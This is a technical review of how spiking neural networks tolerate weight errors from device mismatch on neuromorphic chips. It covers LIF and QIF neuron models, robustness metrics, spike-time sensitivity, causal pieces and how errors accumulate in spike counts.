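# Robustness of spiking neural networks to weight errors on neuromorphic hardware

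## Spiking networks and the gap between trained and deployed weights

In a spiking neural network, each artificial neuron adds up its input over time and sends a brief all-or-none pulse, called a spike, when the total reaches a threshold. Neuromorphic chips run such networks, usually on very little power. Cramer, Billaudelle and colleagues measured 2.4 microjoules per image when BrainScaleS-2, a research chip from Heidelberg University, classified handwritten digits (*Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing*, 2020). Developers usually train the network in software and then copy its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, to the chip.

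On many chips, the deployed weights do not exactly match the trained ones. Transistors and memory cells of the same design vary slightly when manufactured, so the same stored number can produce a stronger connection in one place than in another. The pattern of variation also differs from chip to chip. Büchel, Zendrikov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Supervised training of spiking neural networks for robust deployment* that a deployed network therefore responds differently on each chip, and that calibrating every chip is expensive. Testing the network in software or on one chip does not show exactly how it will respond on others.

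Differences between chips can do little harm if each chip learns its own weights. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) describes an agent that learned to play a game on three physical chips. When the experimenters swapped learning settings between the chips, the agent learned the game in all nine combinations, with one chip slightly ahead of the other two. But each chip still learned its own weights on its own circuits, and a network deployed with finished weights cannot adjust in this way. *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) reports a significant loss of accuracy when non-spiking networks, trained at full numerical precision, were moved to another chip.

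### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The standard neuron model is the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. Pagkalos and Poirazi (2026), in *Decoupling the clocks of learning and computing in spiking neural networks*, simulate it in time steps of length Δt. For a single neuron, one step amounts to:

I(t) = β · I(t−1) + Σⱼ Wⱼ · Xⱼ(t)

Û(t) = α · U(t−1) + R · (1−α) · I(t)

S(t) = 1 if Û(t) > ϑ, otherwise 0

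Here t counts the time steps, Xⱼ(t) is the number of spikes that arrive from input j in step t, and Wⱼ is the weight of that input. The input current I is the sum of the weighted spikes plus a fraction β = exp(−Δt/τₛ) of the current from the previous step, where τₛ is the time constant of the synapse, the connection between two neurons. U is the membrane potential, the running total that determines whether the neuron fires, and Û is its value just before any reset. The leak α = exp(−Δt/τₘ) is the fraction of the potential that remains after one step, where τₘ is the membrane time constant. The membrane resistance R converts current into potential, ϑ is the threshold, and S is the output, 1 for a spike and 0 for none. In a recurrent network, the first line gains a second weighted sum, over the spikes that neurons in the same layer sent in step t−1.

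Because of the leak, a constant current I pushes the potential towards R · I and no further. Pagkalos and Poirazi set R = 5, ϑ = 1 and τₘ = 10 ms, so a steady current of 0.2 or less never causes a spike. A current of 0.25 pushes the potential towards 1.25. With steps of 1 ms, the potential passes the threshold at the seventeenth step, when it reaches about 1.02.

After a spike the potential has to come down, and there are two common rules for this:

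Hard reset: U(t) = Û(t) · (1 − S(t))

Soft reset: U(t) = Û(t) − ϑ · S(t)

In the example, a hard reset returns the potential to 0, while a soft reset keeps the surplus of 0.02, which counts toward the next spike. According to *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021), the soft reset performs better because it keeps this surplus, while the hard reset is more efficient. Both are in current use. In *Combining Convolution and Delay Learning in Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks*, Zebendo, Cicciarella and Rossi (2026) used a hard reset for a dataset of spoken digits and a soft reset for a dataset of spoken commands.

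These details affect a deployed network even when its weights are transferred without error. *Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation* (2023) compares the same networks across several simulators and digital chips, and attributes part of the difference in their results to the timing of spikes and resets and to how each platform discretizes time.

### What the spikes carry

All spikes are alike, so a neuron can convey information only through their number and timing. A count code uses the number of spikes in a time window. Pagkalos and Poirazi measured this number for a simulated LIF neuron and found that it rises almost in proportion to the input current once the neuron starts to fire. Moving a spike slightly within its window does not change the count. However, estimating a firing rate precisely requires many spikes, and therefore fast firing, a long window or a large group of neurons, as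 Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019) discuss in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*.

The other common code uses the time of the first spike: a stronger input reaches the threshold sooner. Cramer and colleagues fed images to BrainScaleS-2 in this form. A pixel of brightness x, between 0 and 1, spikes at

t = τ · ln( x / (x − θ) )

with a time constant τ of 8 microseconds and an input threshold θ of 0.2. A pixel of full brightness spikes after 1.8 microseconds and one of quarter brightness after 12.9. A pixel at or below 0.2 stays silent. One spike per neuron is enough, which makes the code fast and cheap, but a silent neuron has no spike time at all. SpikeProp, an early training method for such codes, accordingly required every hidden neuron to fire exactly once per trial, as Neftci and colleagues recount. *Fast and energy-efficient neuromorphic deep learning with first-spike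 times* (2019) brought first-spike coding to BrainScaleS-2, with a network of 120 hidden neurons.

Many trained networks fit neither description neatly. The digit network of Cramer and colleagues had 246 hidden neurons and kept its accuracy of 97.2% with only about 20 hidden spikes per image, or one for every twelve neurons. With so few spikes, the neurons hardly have a firing rate, and the decision depends on single spikes. The final answer often depends on membrane potentials instead of output spikes. In this network and in those of Pagkalos and Poirazi, the output neurons never fire, and the network chooses the class whose output neuron has the highest membrane potential (the peak over time in one case, the average in the other).

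### Training in software

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Backpropagation works out how each weight should change by multiplying derivatives along the path from the loss back to that weight, and in a spiking network this path runs through every time step. One of these factors is the derivative of the spike with respect to the membrane potential. The spike is a step function, so this derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. A zero factor makes the whole product zero, so the weight is not updated. Surrogate-gradient training keeps the step in the forward pass and uses the derivative of a smooth function in the backward pass. Pagkalos and Poirazi, in their baseline for audio tasks, use 1 / (1 + π²(Û − ϑ)²), which equals 1 at the threshold and 0.29 at a distance of 0.5, so neurons close to firing pass on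 most of the correction. The choice of function does not seem to be critical, since Neftci and colleagues found that a variety of them had been used successfully. Zebendo and colleagues call the method the predominant one for supervised training. The gradient is computed using the weights in the computer's memory, and unless the developer adds something to the procedure, it does not account for what a chip will do to them.

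### How a chip holds a weight

A digital chip, such as Intel's Loihi, stores each weight as bits and computes the membrane potential by arithmetic, so two working copies of the chip hold exactly the same weights. *Mapping high-performance RNNs to in-memory neuromorphic chips* (2019) lists Loihi among the platforms not affected by device mismatch, the variation between circuit elements of identical design. Cramer and colleagues write that digital systems typically run software-trained models without loss. The remaining weight error is mostly rounding, because the chip stores few bits per weight.

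Mixed-signal chips combine digital storage and communication with analogue neurons. On BrainScaleS-2, each synapse circuit holds a 6-bit number that sets the size of a current. An arriving spike sends this current onto a capacitor, whose voltage is the membrane potential. The current can be wrong even when the stored number is right, because the circuits that produce it vary. Neuron circuits vary too. On DYNAP-SE, another mixed-signal chip, parameters can spread by as much as 20% among neurons with shared settings, according to *Robust compression and detection of epileptiform patterns in ECoG*.

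In a memristive chip, the weight is the conductance of a memory cell, which electrical pulses can raise or lower. A voltage across the cell drives a current in proportion to the conductance, so a single device both stores the weight and multiplies the voltage by it. Programming brings the conductance close to its target but seldom matches it exactly, and in some cells the value drifts afterwards. *A CMOL-Like Memristor-CMOS Neuromorphic Chip-Core Demonstrating Stochastic Binary STDP* (2022) presents a physical spiking chip of this kind. Its main flaw was in the neuron circuits rather than the memory cells. The circuits drew unequal currents, and the experimenters compensated by adjusting the threshold of each output neuron.

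### The deployed weight

Whatever the hardware, the weight in force on the chip is the trained weight plus an error:

w′ = w + δ

Büchel, Faber and Muir (2021), in *Network insensitivity to parameter noise via adversarial regularization*, model the error δ, or weight perturbation, as a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ζ · |w|, where ζ is the mismatch level. At ζ = 0.2, a weight of 0.5 has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Because larger weights get proportionally larger errors, a developer can't make the errors relatively smaller by scaling up all the weights, as would be possible if the errors had a fixed size.

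Making one such draw for every weight in the network and then holding the values fixed simulates one chip. The simulation is incomplete because real chips also vary in their thresholds and time constants, and Büchel and colleagues leave this variation out of their experiments.

The same noise percentage can mean different error sizes in different papers. Pagkalos and Poirazi scale their weight noise to the full range of values an array's weights can take, so 10% noise gives a weight at one tenth of that range an error as large as the weight itself. At ζ = 0.1, the typical error of that weight is one tenth as large.

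### Yardsticks of robustness

The most common measure is mean accuracy over many simulated chips, which estimates how the network will do on an average chip. The chips have to be new to the network, so Pagkalos and Poirazi test each network on 20 simulated chips that played no part in its training. During training, they picked the epoch (one pass through the training data) with the best validation accuracy, and the test at that epoch used the same draw of weight noise as the validation. The chosen epoch tended to suit that draw, so its test accuracy was too high for other chips. A team that tunes its network on its only physical chip may likewise overestimate the network's accuracy on other chips.

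Mean accuracy can hide a few very bad chips, and a manufacturer has to sell those too, so the accuracy of the worst chip in the sample also matters. This minimum tends to fall as the sample grows, so minimums over 20 and 100 chips are not comparable.

Worst-case accuracy is a network's accuracy under the most harmful weight change allowed, however unlikely that change is. Each weight w may move by at most ζ · |w| in either direction, and a search called a parameter attack looks for the most harmful combination of changes. Büchel and colleagues ran one at ζ = 0.1 on a non-spiking network that classifies images of clothing. Its accuracy fell from 91.40% to 17.50%, whereas a random change of the same magnitude left it at 90.63%. Manufacturing errors are not chosen to cause harm, so accuracy under attack is a poor forecast for any real chip. It does show how far accuracy could fall, but the true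 worst case may be lower still, because the search may miss the most harmful change.

Retained accuracy is a network's accuracy under an error as a percentage of its error-free accuracy. Pagkalos and Poirazi adopted it because the networks they compared had very different error-free accuracies, 92.81% and 77.16% for two training methods on the same architecture. It isolates the effect of the error, but a less accurate network can score higher on it.

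For example, Büchel and colleagues simulated a recurrent spiking network trained to recognise six classes of speech command. One version used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Another used adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which trains against harmful weight changes. They trained each version twice and tested it on 100 simulated chips per mismatch level. The retained accuracies below are calculated from their mean accuracies.

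| Mismatch level ζ | Training | Mean accuracy | Worst chip | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dropout | 79.02% | – | 100% |
| 0 | AWP | 82.38% | – | 100% |
| 0.2 | Dropout | 78.58% | 75.85% | 99.4% |
| 0.2 | AWP | 80.58% | 78.69% | 97.8% |
| 0.3 | Dropout | 77.18% | 74.43% | 97.7% |
| 0.3 | AWP | 77.47% | 70.88% | 94.0% |

At ζ = 0.2, the dropout network has better retained accuracy, but the AWP network is the better one to ship because it is two percentage points more accurate on the average chip and nearly three points more accurate on the worst one. At ζ = 0.3, their mean accuracies are almost equal, but the worst AWP chip is three and a half points less accurate than the worst dropout chip, so a manufacturer that cares about its weakest chips would choose dropout.

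Retained accuracy also has a floor above zero. If the six classes were equally common, random guessing would score about 17%, which would be 20% retained accuracy for a network that started at 82%.

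## How a small weight change moves, creates or removes a spike

A weight error affects a spiking network's output by moving a spike, removing one, or creating one that the trained network did not have. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise, the output changes continuously with the weights, so a small enough error always has a small effect. Spiking networks lack this guarantee. Singh, Fono and Kutyniok (2023), in *Expressivity of Spiking Neural Networks*, proved that even a simplified spiking network can compute functions with jumps, which a ReLU network cannot.

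### The slope at the threshold

Until a neuron first fires, its membrane potential is a weighted sum of the effects of its inputs:

U(t) = Σⱼ wⱼ · Kⱼ(t)

Here Kⱼ(t) is the potential that input j would produce at time t if its weight were 1. The neuron fires at the time t* when the potential reaches the threshold, so U(t*) = ϑ. A small change in wⱼ shifts t*, but the potential at the new spike time still equals ϑ. Differentiating U(t*) = ϑ with respect to wⱼ therefore gives

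Kⱼ(t*) + U′(t*) · dt*/dwⱼ = 0

dt*/dwⱼ = −Kⱼ(t*) / U′(t*)

where U′(t*) is the slope of the potential at the moment of the spike. The numerator is small for an input that has only just arrived, so an error in its weight hardly moves the spike. The denominator matters more. If the potential is rising steeply, the neuron soon makes up for a small loss of input. If it is rising slowly, the same loss causes a long delay. As the slope approaches zero, the derivative grows without limit, and at a slope of zero the potential may only touch the threshold, so that any further loss removes the spike.

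On a chip, all the weights are wrong at once. If the errors are small and independent, with mismatch level ζ, the standard deviation of the spike time is approximately

ζ · √( Σⱼ (wⱼ · Kⱼ(t*))² ) / U′(t*)

Excitatory inputs (positive weights) and inhibitory inputs (negative weights) cancel in the potential, but their errors do not. Suppose the threshold is 1 and ζ is 0.1. A single input that contributes 1 has an error of 0.1 at the threshold. Contributions of +3 and −2 also add up to 1, but their combined error is 0.36, so the spike time varies more than three times as much if the slope is the same.

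### One input, without and with leak

The simplest case is a neuron without leak that receives one input spike at time 0. Its potential climbs towards w and stays there:

U(t) = w · (1 − exp(−t/τₛ))

If w is greater than ϑ, the neuron fires at

t* = τₛ · ln( w / (w − ϑ) )

This has the same form as the rule that turned pixel brightness into spike times on BrainScaleS-2. The slope at the threshold is (w − ϑ)/τₛ, so it depends only on how far the weight exceeds the threshold. The spike times below are for τₛ = 10 ms and ϑ = 1.

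| Weight | Slope at threshold | Spike time | After a 10% loss of weight | After a 10% gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 per ms | 6.9 ms | 8.1 ms | 6.1 ms |
| 1.5 | 0.05 per ms | 11.0 ms | 13.5 ms | 9.3 ms |
| 1.1 | 0.01 per ms | 24.0 ms | no spike | 17.5 ms |

The derivative predicts that losing a fraction ε of the weight delays the spike by about ε · τₛ · ϑ/(w − ϑ). For a weight of 2 and a 10% loss, that is 1.0 ms, close to the true 1.2 ms. For a weight of 1.1, the predicted delay is 10 ms, which would put the spike at 34 ms, but the weight falls to 0.99 and the neuron never fires. The derivative describes how an existing spike moves and cannot be used to tell whether the spike will survive. A weight error can also create a spike, as when a 10% gain makes a silent neuron with a weight of 0.95 fire at 31 ms.

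With random errors, the weight of 1.1 falls below the threshold on about 18% of chips at ζ = 0.1 and about 32% at ζ = 0.2. The weight of 2 does so on fewer than one chip in a million at ζ = 0.1 and about 0.6% of chips at ζ = 0.2. If the threshold stays the same, larger weights make the crossing steeper and the spike less vulnerable to weight errors. But the neuron also fires sooner, perhaps before inputs that it was supposed to take into account have arrived.

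A leak changes how the spike disappears. Klos and Memmesheimer (2023), in *Smooth Exact Gradient Descent Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, use a membrane time constant of 10 ms and a synaptic one of 5 ms. With these values, a single input to an LIF neuron produces the potential

U(t) = 2w · (exp(−t/τₘ) − exp(−t/τₛ))

which peaks at w/2 after 6.9 ms and then decays. The neuron needs a weight of at least 2 to reach a threshold of 1. At a weight of 2.2 it fires at 4.3 ms, and a 10% loss removes the spike. Without leak, a weakening spike drifts to later and later times before it vanishes. With leak, it never comes later than 6.9 ms. It vanishes in the middle of the trial (one run of fixed length), when other neurons may still depend on it. As Klos and Memmesheimer show, the slope at the threshold falls to zero at that point and the derivative diverges.

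### Spikes that do not move at all

In a simulation with time steps, or on a digital chip, a spike can only move by whole steps. The example neuron of the previous section, driven by a constant current of 0.25, fires at step 17. It still fires at step 17 if the current falls by 2%, but it fires at step 22 if the current falls by 10%, and never fires if the current falls by 20%. A flipped spike is one that an error adds or removes at a given neuron and time step. Moving the spike from step 17 to step 22 counts as two flipped spikes, one removed and one added, while losing it counts as one. The number of flipped spikes therefore does not measure the change in the total number of spikes.

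Something similar happens in continuous time if each input makes the potential jump instantly instead of raising it gradually, as in the LIF neurons studied in *Quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons exhibit less fragmented loss landscapes* (Memmesheimer and Klos, 2026). When an input pushes the potential over the threshold, the neuron spikes at the moment the input arrives. A slightly smaller weight gives exactly the same spike time, so the derivative of the spike time with respect to the weight is zero. It stays zero until the input can no longer push the potential over the threshold, and then the spike moves to a later time or disappears. A spike with a zero derivative can therefore be very safe or close to being lost.

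### Causal pieces

With many inputs, the spike time also depends on which of them arrive in time to matter. Dold and Petersen (2025), in *Causal pieces*, analyse this for feedforward networks of neurons without leak, in which each neuron fires at most once. The causal set of a neuron contains the inputs that arrive before it fires. If the input spikes arrive at times tⱼ, the neuron fires at

t* = τₛ · ln( Σⱼ wⱼ · exp(tⱼ/τₛ) / (Σⱼ wⱼ − ϑ) )

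where both sums run only over the causal set. Inputs that arrive later have no effect on this spike, whatever their weights.

In a whole network, tracing the output neurons' causal sets back to the input, layer by layer, gives the subnetwork that produced the output. A causal piece is a region of possible inputs and weights in which this subnetwork stays the same. Inside a piece, the sums in the formula above keep the same terms, so the spike times change smoothly.

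Dold and Petersen also prove a limit on how fast they can change. Let a and b be two combinations of input times and weights in the same piece of a single neuron, and let ‖a − b‖ be the largest difference between any two corresponding entries. Then

|t*(a) − t*(b)| ≤ 2 · |C| · max(W̄/δ, τₛ/δ) · ‖a − b‖

A function with such a limit is called Lipschitz continuous. The number of inputs in the causal set, |C|, appears because separate errors can all shift the spike in the same direction. W̄ is the size of the largest weight and matters when input spikes move. The synaptic time constant τₛ matters when weights change, because a slower synapse lengthens every delay. The surplus δ is the amount by which the sum of the weights in the causal set exceeds the threshold. The slope of the potential at the spike is δ/τₛ, so a small δ produces the shallow crossing described earlier.

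If only the weights change, the proof gives a simpler limit on the shift, |C| · τₛ/δ times the largest weight error. Take five inputs whose weights add up to 2, with a threshold of 1 and τₛ = 10 ms. If each weight is off by at most 0.05, the surplus δ is at least 0.75, and the spike moves by at most 3.3 ms as long as the causal set stays the same. The limit is conservative because it assumes that every error has its full effect and acts in the same direction. Limits also exist for whole networks, but the constants of successive layers multiply, so the guarantee weakens with depth.

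The formula also does not hold for neurons with leak, because the surplus no longer measures the slope. In the LIF example above, a weight of 1.5 exceeds the threshold by 0.5 but produces no spike. At a weight of 2.02, the surplus is 1.02, so τₛ/δ would limit the shift to 4.9 ms per unit of weight, but the true rate is 22 ms.

At the border between two pieces, an output spike coincides with the arrival of another input. If the weights of the enlarged causal set still add up to more than the threshold, the potential keeps rising and the spike time changes continuously. If a strong inhibitory input brings the sum below the threshold, the neuron spikes only after further excitatory input, so the spike time jumps. If too little excitatory input follows, the neuron does not spike. The limit on the rate of change does not apply across a jump, because two sets of weights on either side of the border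 can be arbitrarily similar while their spike times remain far apart.

Capable networks normally have borders between causal pieces. Dold and Petersen trained 200 small networks from different random starting weights on an artificial task with three classes. The more causal pieces the training data occupied before training, the more accurate the network tended to be afterwards (accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of pieces). This doesn't show whether networks with many pieces also lose more spikes to weight errors, since a spike can cross many borders without a jump. The number of pieces may also have a practical limit. Dold, Elbrächter and Petersen (2026), in *Upper Bounds on the Number of Causal Pieces in Spiking Neural Networks*, discuss a design in which the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth. Its spikes get closer together with each layer,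 and they point out that analogue noise or limited time resolution may prevent it from working on real hardware.

### Jumps caused by inhibition

Inhibition can make a spike sensitive to small weight errors even when the potential crosses the threshold steeply. In the first row of the table above, a weight of 2 gave a spike at 6.9 ms, and the neuron still fired when the weight was 10% lower. Suppose an inhibitory input with a weight of −1.5 also arrives at 7 ms. With correct weights, the neuron fires just before the inhibition arrives. If the excitatory weight is 1% lower, the spike would come at 7.03 ms, but the potential is already falling by then and the neuron never fires. The slope at the threshold is the same as before, so the derivative doesn't reveal this risk. To withstand weight errors, a spike needs both a steep crossing and enough time before the next strong inhibitory input.

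*Stable Learning Using Spiking Neural Networks Equipped With Affine Encoders and Decoders* (Neuman, Dold and Petersen, 2024) gives an example in which the output spike jumps to a later time instead of vanishing. After each input spike arrives, it changes the potential linearly, with a slope equal to its weight, and the neuron fires when the potential reaches 1. Three inputs with weights 1, −1 and 1 fire together at time 0, and their spikes take 0, 1 and 2 time units to arrive. The first input alone lifts the potential to 1 at time 1, so the neuron fires just as the inhibitory spike arrives. If the inhibitory spike arrives slightly earlier, the potential levels off just below 1 and starts to rise again only at time 2. The output spike then comes just after time 2, at least one time unit later than before, however small the change in the delay.

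This example changes a delay, but a weight error has the same effect. If the first weight is 0.99 instead of 1, an error of 1%, the potential reaches 0.99 at time 1, sinks to 0.98 by time 2 and crosses the threshold at 2.02, about twice the original spike time.

Jumps like this also occur in trained networks. Memmesheimer and Klos trained simulated LIF networks with 128 hidden neurons to recognise spoken digits and followed how the loss changed along a single training step. The loss jumped at one point because a small change in the input weights let a hidden neuron reach the threshold just before an inhibitory input that had previously stopped it. The neuron reset after this new spike, so one of its later spikes disappeared. The number of spikes was unchanged, but the rest of the network received one of them earlier.

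### Positive weights only

Neuman and colleagues remove the jumps by allowing only positive weights. The potential then never falls before a spike, so it crosses the threshold at exactly one time, and that time depends continuously on every weight. For two such networks with the same connections, they prove that no output spike time differs by more than

L · (1 + 1/b²) · Δ

where L is the number of layers, b is the smallest weight in either network and Δ is the largest difference in any weight or delay. With three layers, weights of at least 0.5 and errors of at most 0.05, the output spikes move by at most 0.75 time units, where one unit is the time that a single input of weight 1 needs to reach the threshold. The limit grows only in proportion to the depth. But it becomes useless if weights can be close to zero, because a neuron that depends on one very weak input takes very long to fire,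 and a small error changes this time a great deal.

Mismatch rarely breaks the restriction on the weights' signs. At ζ = 0.1, a positive weight turns negative only if its error is more than ten standard deviations below the mean.

If all weights are positive, delaying an input can only delay the output or leave it unchanged, so the network can compute only functions that never decrease. Neuman and colleagues therefore add an ordinary linear layer with weights of either sign before the spiking network and another after it. The whole network can then approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. In simulations with one spiking layer, it classified handwritten digits and images of clothing slightly more accurately than the same network with spiking weights of both signs. Dold and Petersen likewise trained networks with two hidden layers of positive weights and a signed output layer,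 and reached accuracies similar to those of non-spiking networks on three tasks. Removing inhibition therefore need not reduce accuracy much on simple tasks. However, if the signed layers run on analogue circuits, their weights have errors too. The spiking model was not available on neuromorphic chips when Neuman and colleagues wrote, although they expect that a neuron circuit with very little leak could approximate it.

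Positive weights also do not prevent long delays. In the neuron without leak described by Dold and Petersen, the spike time changes continuously with the weights as long as each neuron's weights add up to more than the threshold. Suppose such a neuron has an input of weight 1.1 at time 0 and another of weight 1 at 50 ms. With correct weights, it fires at 24.0 ms. If the first weight is 10% too low, the neuron does not reach threshold until the second input arrives, and it fires at 50.2 ms. The spike time changes without a jump as the weight falls, but the 26 ms delay may harm the network as much as a missing spike.

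### Quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons

Another way to avoid jumps is to change the neuron and keep the inhibition. Klos and Memmesheimer use the quadratic integrate-and-fire (QIF) neuron, whose membrane potential V follows

dV/dt = V · (V − 1) + I

with time measured in units of the membrane time constant. Without input, a potential below 1 returns to rest at 0. A potential above 1 amplifies itself, rises faster and faster, and reaches infinity within a finite time. That moment counts as the spike, after which V restarts from minus infinity and quickly recovers.

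Klos and Memmesheimer prove that a QIF neuron's spikes appear and disappear only at the end of the trial, and otherwise shift continuously as weights and input times change. This is because the neuron's potential is infinitely steep when it spikes, whereas the slope of an LIF neuron's potential can fall to zero at the threshold. For the proof, they convert V into a phase that always crosses its threshold at a rate of exactly 1, so the denominator of the spike-time derivative is never zero. An inhibitory input that arrives just before the spike has almost no effect, because it is negligible compared with the neuron's own upswing. A spike can therefore vanish only by moving later until it passes the end of the trial, when it can no longer influence other neurons.

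The proof covers inputs whose currents decay gradually. If each input makes the potential jump instantly, the spike times are still continuous, but their derivatives can change abruptly when two spikes swap order. *From LIF to QIF* (Wan, Karniadakis and Stinis, 2025) therefore describes the spike time in this case as a piecewise smooth function of the weights.

For a network with weight errors, continuity makes the response predictable, but it does not make it small. A single QIF neuron shows the difference. If an input lifts its potential from rest to V₀ and no further current flows, it fires at

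t* = τₘ · ln( V₀ / (V₀ − 1) )

This is the formula for the one-input neuron without leak, with V₀ in place of the weight and a threshold of 1. With τₘ = 10 ms, the spike comes at 6.9 ms for V₀ = 2 and at 24.0 ms for V₀ = 1.1. As V₀ falls from 1.1 towards 1, the delay grows continuously and without limit, though a trial of 100 ms still contains the spike at V₀ = 1.0001. Training in small enough steps would follow the spike as it moves later. A chip error that reduces V₀ by 10%, straight from 1.1 to 0.99, skips these longer delays and again removes the spike.

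Large shifts also occurred when Klos and Memmesheimer trained a simulated recurrent network of ten QIF neurons. Some spike times changed so abruptly between training steps that they seemed to jump, and the change looked continuous only with smaller steps. In a separate simulation, they gave single neurons random input and measured how strongly each spike time depended on one input weight. The most sensitive spikes were late ones that had only just entered the trial. Sensitivity was lower when the input varied less, and when a constant drive made the neuron fire by itself.

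Memmesheimer and Klos compared the two neuron types directly in networks that classify spoken digits. They searched for good training settings for each type and then trained ten networks with the best ones. The QIF networks reached 90.1% accuracy and the LIF networks 79.2%. Of the training steps that should have lowered the loss according to the gradient, 90% did so with QIF neurons and 75% with LIF neurons. This is evidence that the derivative predicts the effect of small weight changes better in QIF networks. However, mismatch differs from a training step because it changes every weight at random and often by much more.

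The networks in this comparison choose the class whose output neuron fires first. In the LIF networks, the first output spike came on average only 3 ms before the second, compared with 28 ms in the QIF networks. Memmesheimer and Klos note that nearly simultaneous output spikes are highly susceptible to the noise found in many neuromorphic systems. A weight error that shifts one output spike by a few milliseconds could likewise change the answer. When Memmesheimer and Klos selected LIF settings that kept the output spikes 29 ms apart, accuracy fell to 50.8%. The QIF networks would probably tolerate weight errors better because of their wider gap, but these experiments did not test this.

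All of these results concern learning in software, where the network uses exactly the weights the computer has stored. Klos and Memmesheimer mention that engineers have built QIF neurons as analogue circuits. A physical voltage cannot reach infinity, so a circuit has to register a spike at some finite voltage, where the slope is steep but not infinite, and the guarantee could hold only approximately. The circuit's parameters would also vary from neuron to neuron, and the proof of continuity does not bound how far that variation would move the spikes.

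## How weight errors change spike counts and spread through a network

A weight acts every time its input spikes, so a single weight error can affect the membrane potential many times in one trial. In a count code, the damage depends on how many output spikes the error adds or removes.

### The spike count as a staircase

Take a neuron without leak, with a soft reset and a threshold of 1. One input sends it 20 spikes, and each of them raises the potential by the weight, 0.32. Together they add 6.4, so the neuron fires 6 times and keeps a potential of 0.4. For any positive weight below the threshold, the number of output spikes after n input spikes is

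N = ⌊ n · w / ϑ ⌋

where the brackets stand for rounding down. As the weight grows, the count stays the same for a while and then jumps by one, like a staircase. With 20 input spikes each step is 0.05 wide, and the count is 6 for weights between 0.30 and 0.35. The table assumes that each input spike arrives in its own time step.

| Weight | Change | Neuron fires at input spike | Output spikes | Flipped spikes |
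|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | none | 4, 7, 10, 13, 16, 19 | 6 | – |
| 0.3296 | +3% | 4, 7, 10, 13, 16, 19 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.34 | +6.25% | 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.352 | +10% | 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 20 | 7 | 13 |
| 0.288 | −10% | 4, 7, 11, 14, 18 | 5 | 7 |

A 3% increase changes nothing. A 6.25% increase leaves the count at 6, but every spike comes one step earlier, which makes 12 flipped spikes. A later neuron that only adds up spikes over the whole trial would receive the same total, but one that has to fire before an inhibitory input arrives might respond differently. Pagkalos and Poirazi train networks on spike counts and expect these networks to tolerate hardware defects better, because such timing shifts do not affect the counts.

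At a mismatch level of ζ = 0.1, the spike count stays at 6 on about 56% of chips, falls on 27% and rises on 17%. More input spikes make the steps narrower. With ten times as many, the count would be almost proportional to the weight, so a 3% weight error would change the count by about 3%.

The staircase also describes neurons with many inputs of either sign. Moser and Lunglmayr (2023), in *Spiking Neural Networks in the Alexiewicz Topology*, treat the neuron as a device that rounds its input to whole multiples of the threshold. They measure the size of a series of contributions aᵢ, arriving at times tᵢ, by

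A = maxₙ | Σᵢ≤ₙ aᵢ · exp(−(tₙ − tᵢ)/τₘ) |

which, without leak, is simply the largest running total, ignoring its sign. By this measure, the neuron's output always differs from its input by less than one threshold. *Quantization in Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) gives a proof by induction over the input spikes.

The result requires a modified soft reset. If a strong input lifts the potential to several times the threshold, the neuron subtracts as many whole thresholds as fit and sends a single spike of that size. It also sends negative spikes when the potential falls to −ϑ. Neither case arises in the example above, so the ordinary soft reset gives the same output.

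### Errors that add up and errors that cancel

A weight error δ has the same effect as an extra input that adds δ to the potential whenever the real input spikes. In the example, a 10% error adds 0.032 per input spike, which totals 0.64 after 20 spikes. If the error changed sign with each spike, the running total would never exceed 0.032. With weights alternating between 0.352 and 0.288, the neuron still fires at the same six input spikes as before, although each error is as large as in the last two rows of the table.

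Moser and Lunglmayr prove a limit that depends on this running total. If errors of total size A(ν) enter a neuron, they change its output, by the same measure, by at most

γ · ⌈ A(ν)/ϑ ⌉ · ϑ

where the brackets stand for rounding up. The factor γ is 1 without leak and between 2 and 3 with leak. For the constant 10% error, A(ν) is 0.64, so the number of spikes fired up to any moment can differ by at most one. Even an extremely slow leak raises γ to at least 2, because a potential that would exactly have reached the threshold can then fall just short of it.

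Device mismatch gives each synapse a constant error, set during manufacturing, that pushes the potential in the same direction whenever the input spikes. If temporal noise instead produced a new 10% error for each spike, the errors would partly cancel, and their total over 20 spikes would have a standard deviation of only 0.14. The spike count would then change in about 0.3% of trials, whereas constant errors of the same size change it on 44% of chips.

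Independent errors in 20 different synapses that each deliver one spike cancel to the same extent. But if the same inputs keep firing, as they do when a network processes a still image, their errors cancel no further, and the remaining error is again a constant bias that adds up over time.

A leak limits the accumulation. Suppose an input spikes every millisecond and its weight is 0.02 too large. After 20 spikes, the error in the potential is 0.40 without leak but only 0.18 with a membrane time constant of 10 ms, and it can never exceed 0.21. (These figures leave out resets.)

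If a weight error does not change the step in which a neuron fires, a hard reset removes the accumulated error, because the potential returns to 0 either way. But the same small error can take effect again after every reset. With a hard reset and a weight of 0.495, the neuron in the example needs three input spikes for each output spike and fires 6 times. With a weight of 0.505, it needs only two and fires 10 times. With a soft reset, it would fire 9 times at the lower weight and 10 times at the higher one.

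### Flipped spikes and accuracy

In *SpikeQ*, Sun, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained network's accuracy depends on the size of its errors or on the spikes they flip. They used PreAct-ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The simulated network ran for four time steps per image and classified 73.78% of the test images correctly without errors. The researchers then injected errors into every neuron and compared errors that had equal mean squared error (the average of the squared errors), a measure that ignores sign and timing.

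Some tests added errors to the input current, which is what a weight error disturbs. One version added a constant error, such as +0.2ϑ at every step, and another alternated between +0.2ϑ and −0.2ϑ. The constant errors lowered accuracy far more than the alternating ones.

Errors added directly to the membrane potential caused a sharp drop in accuracy. In a second run, the experimenters reversed the sign of any error that would have pushed the potential across the threshold. This eliminated almost all of the accuracy loss without changing the mean squared error.

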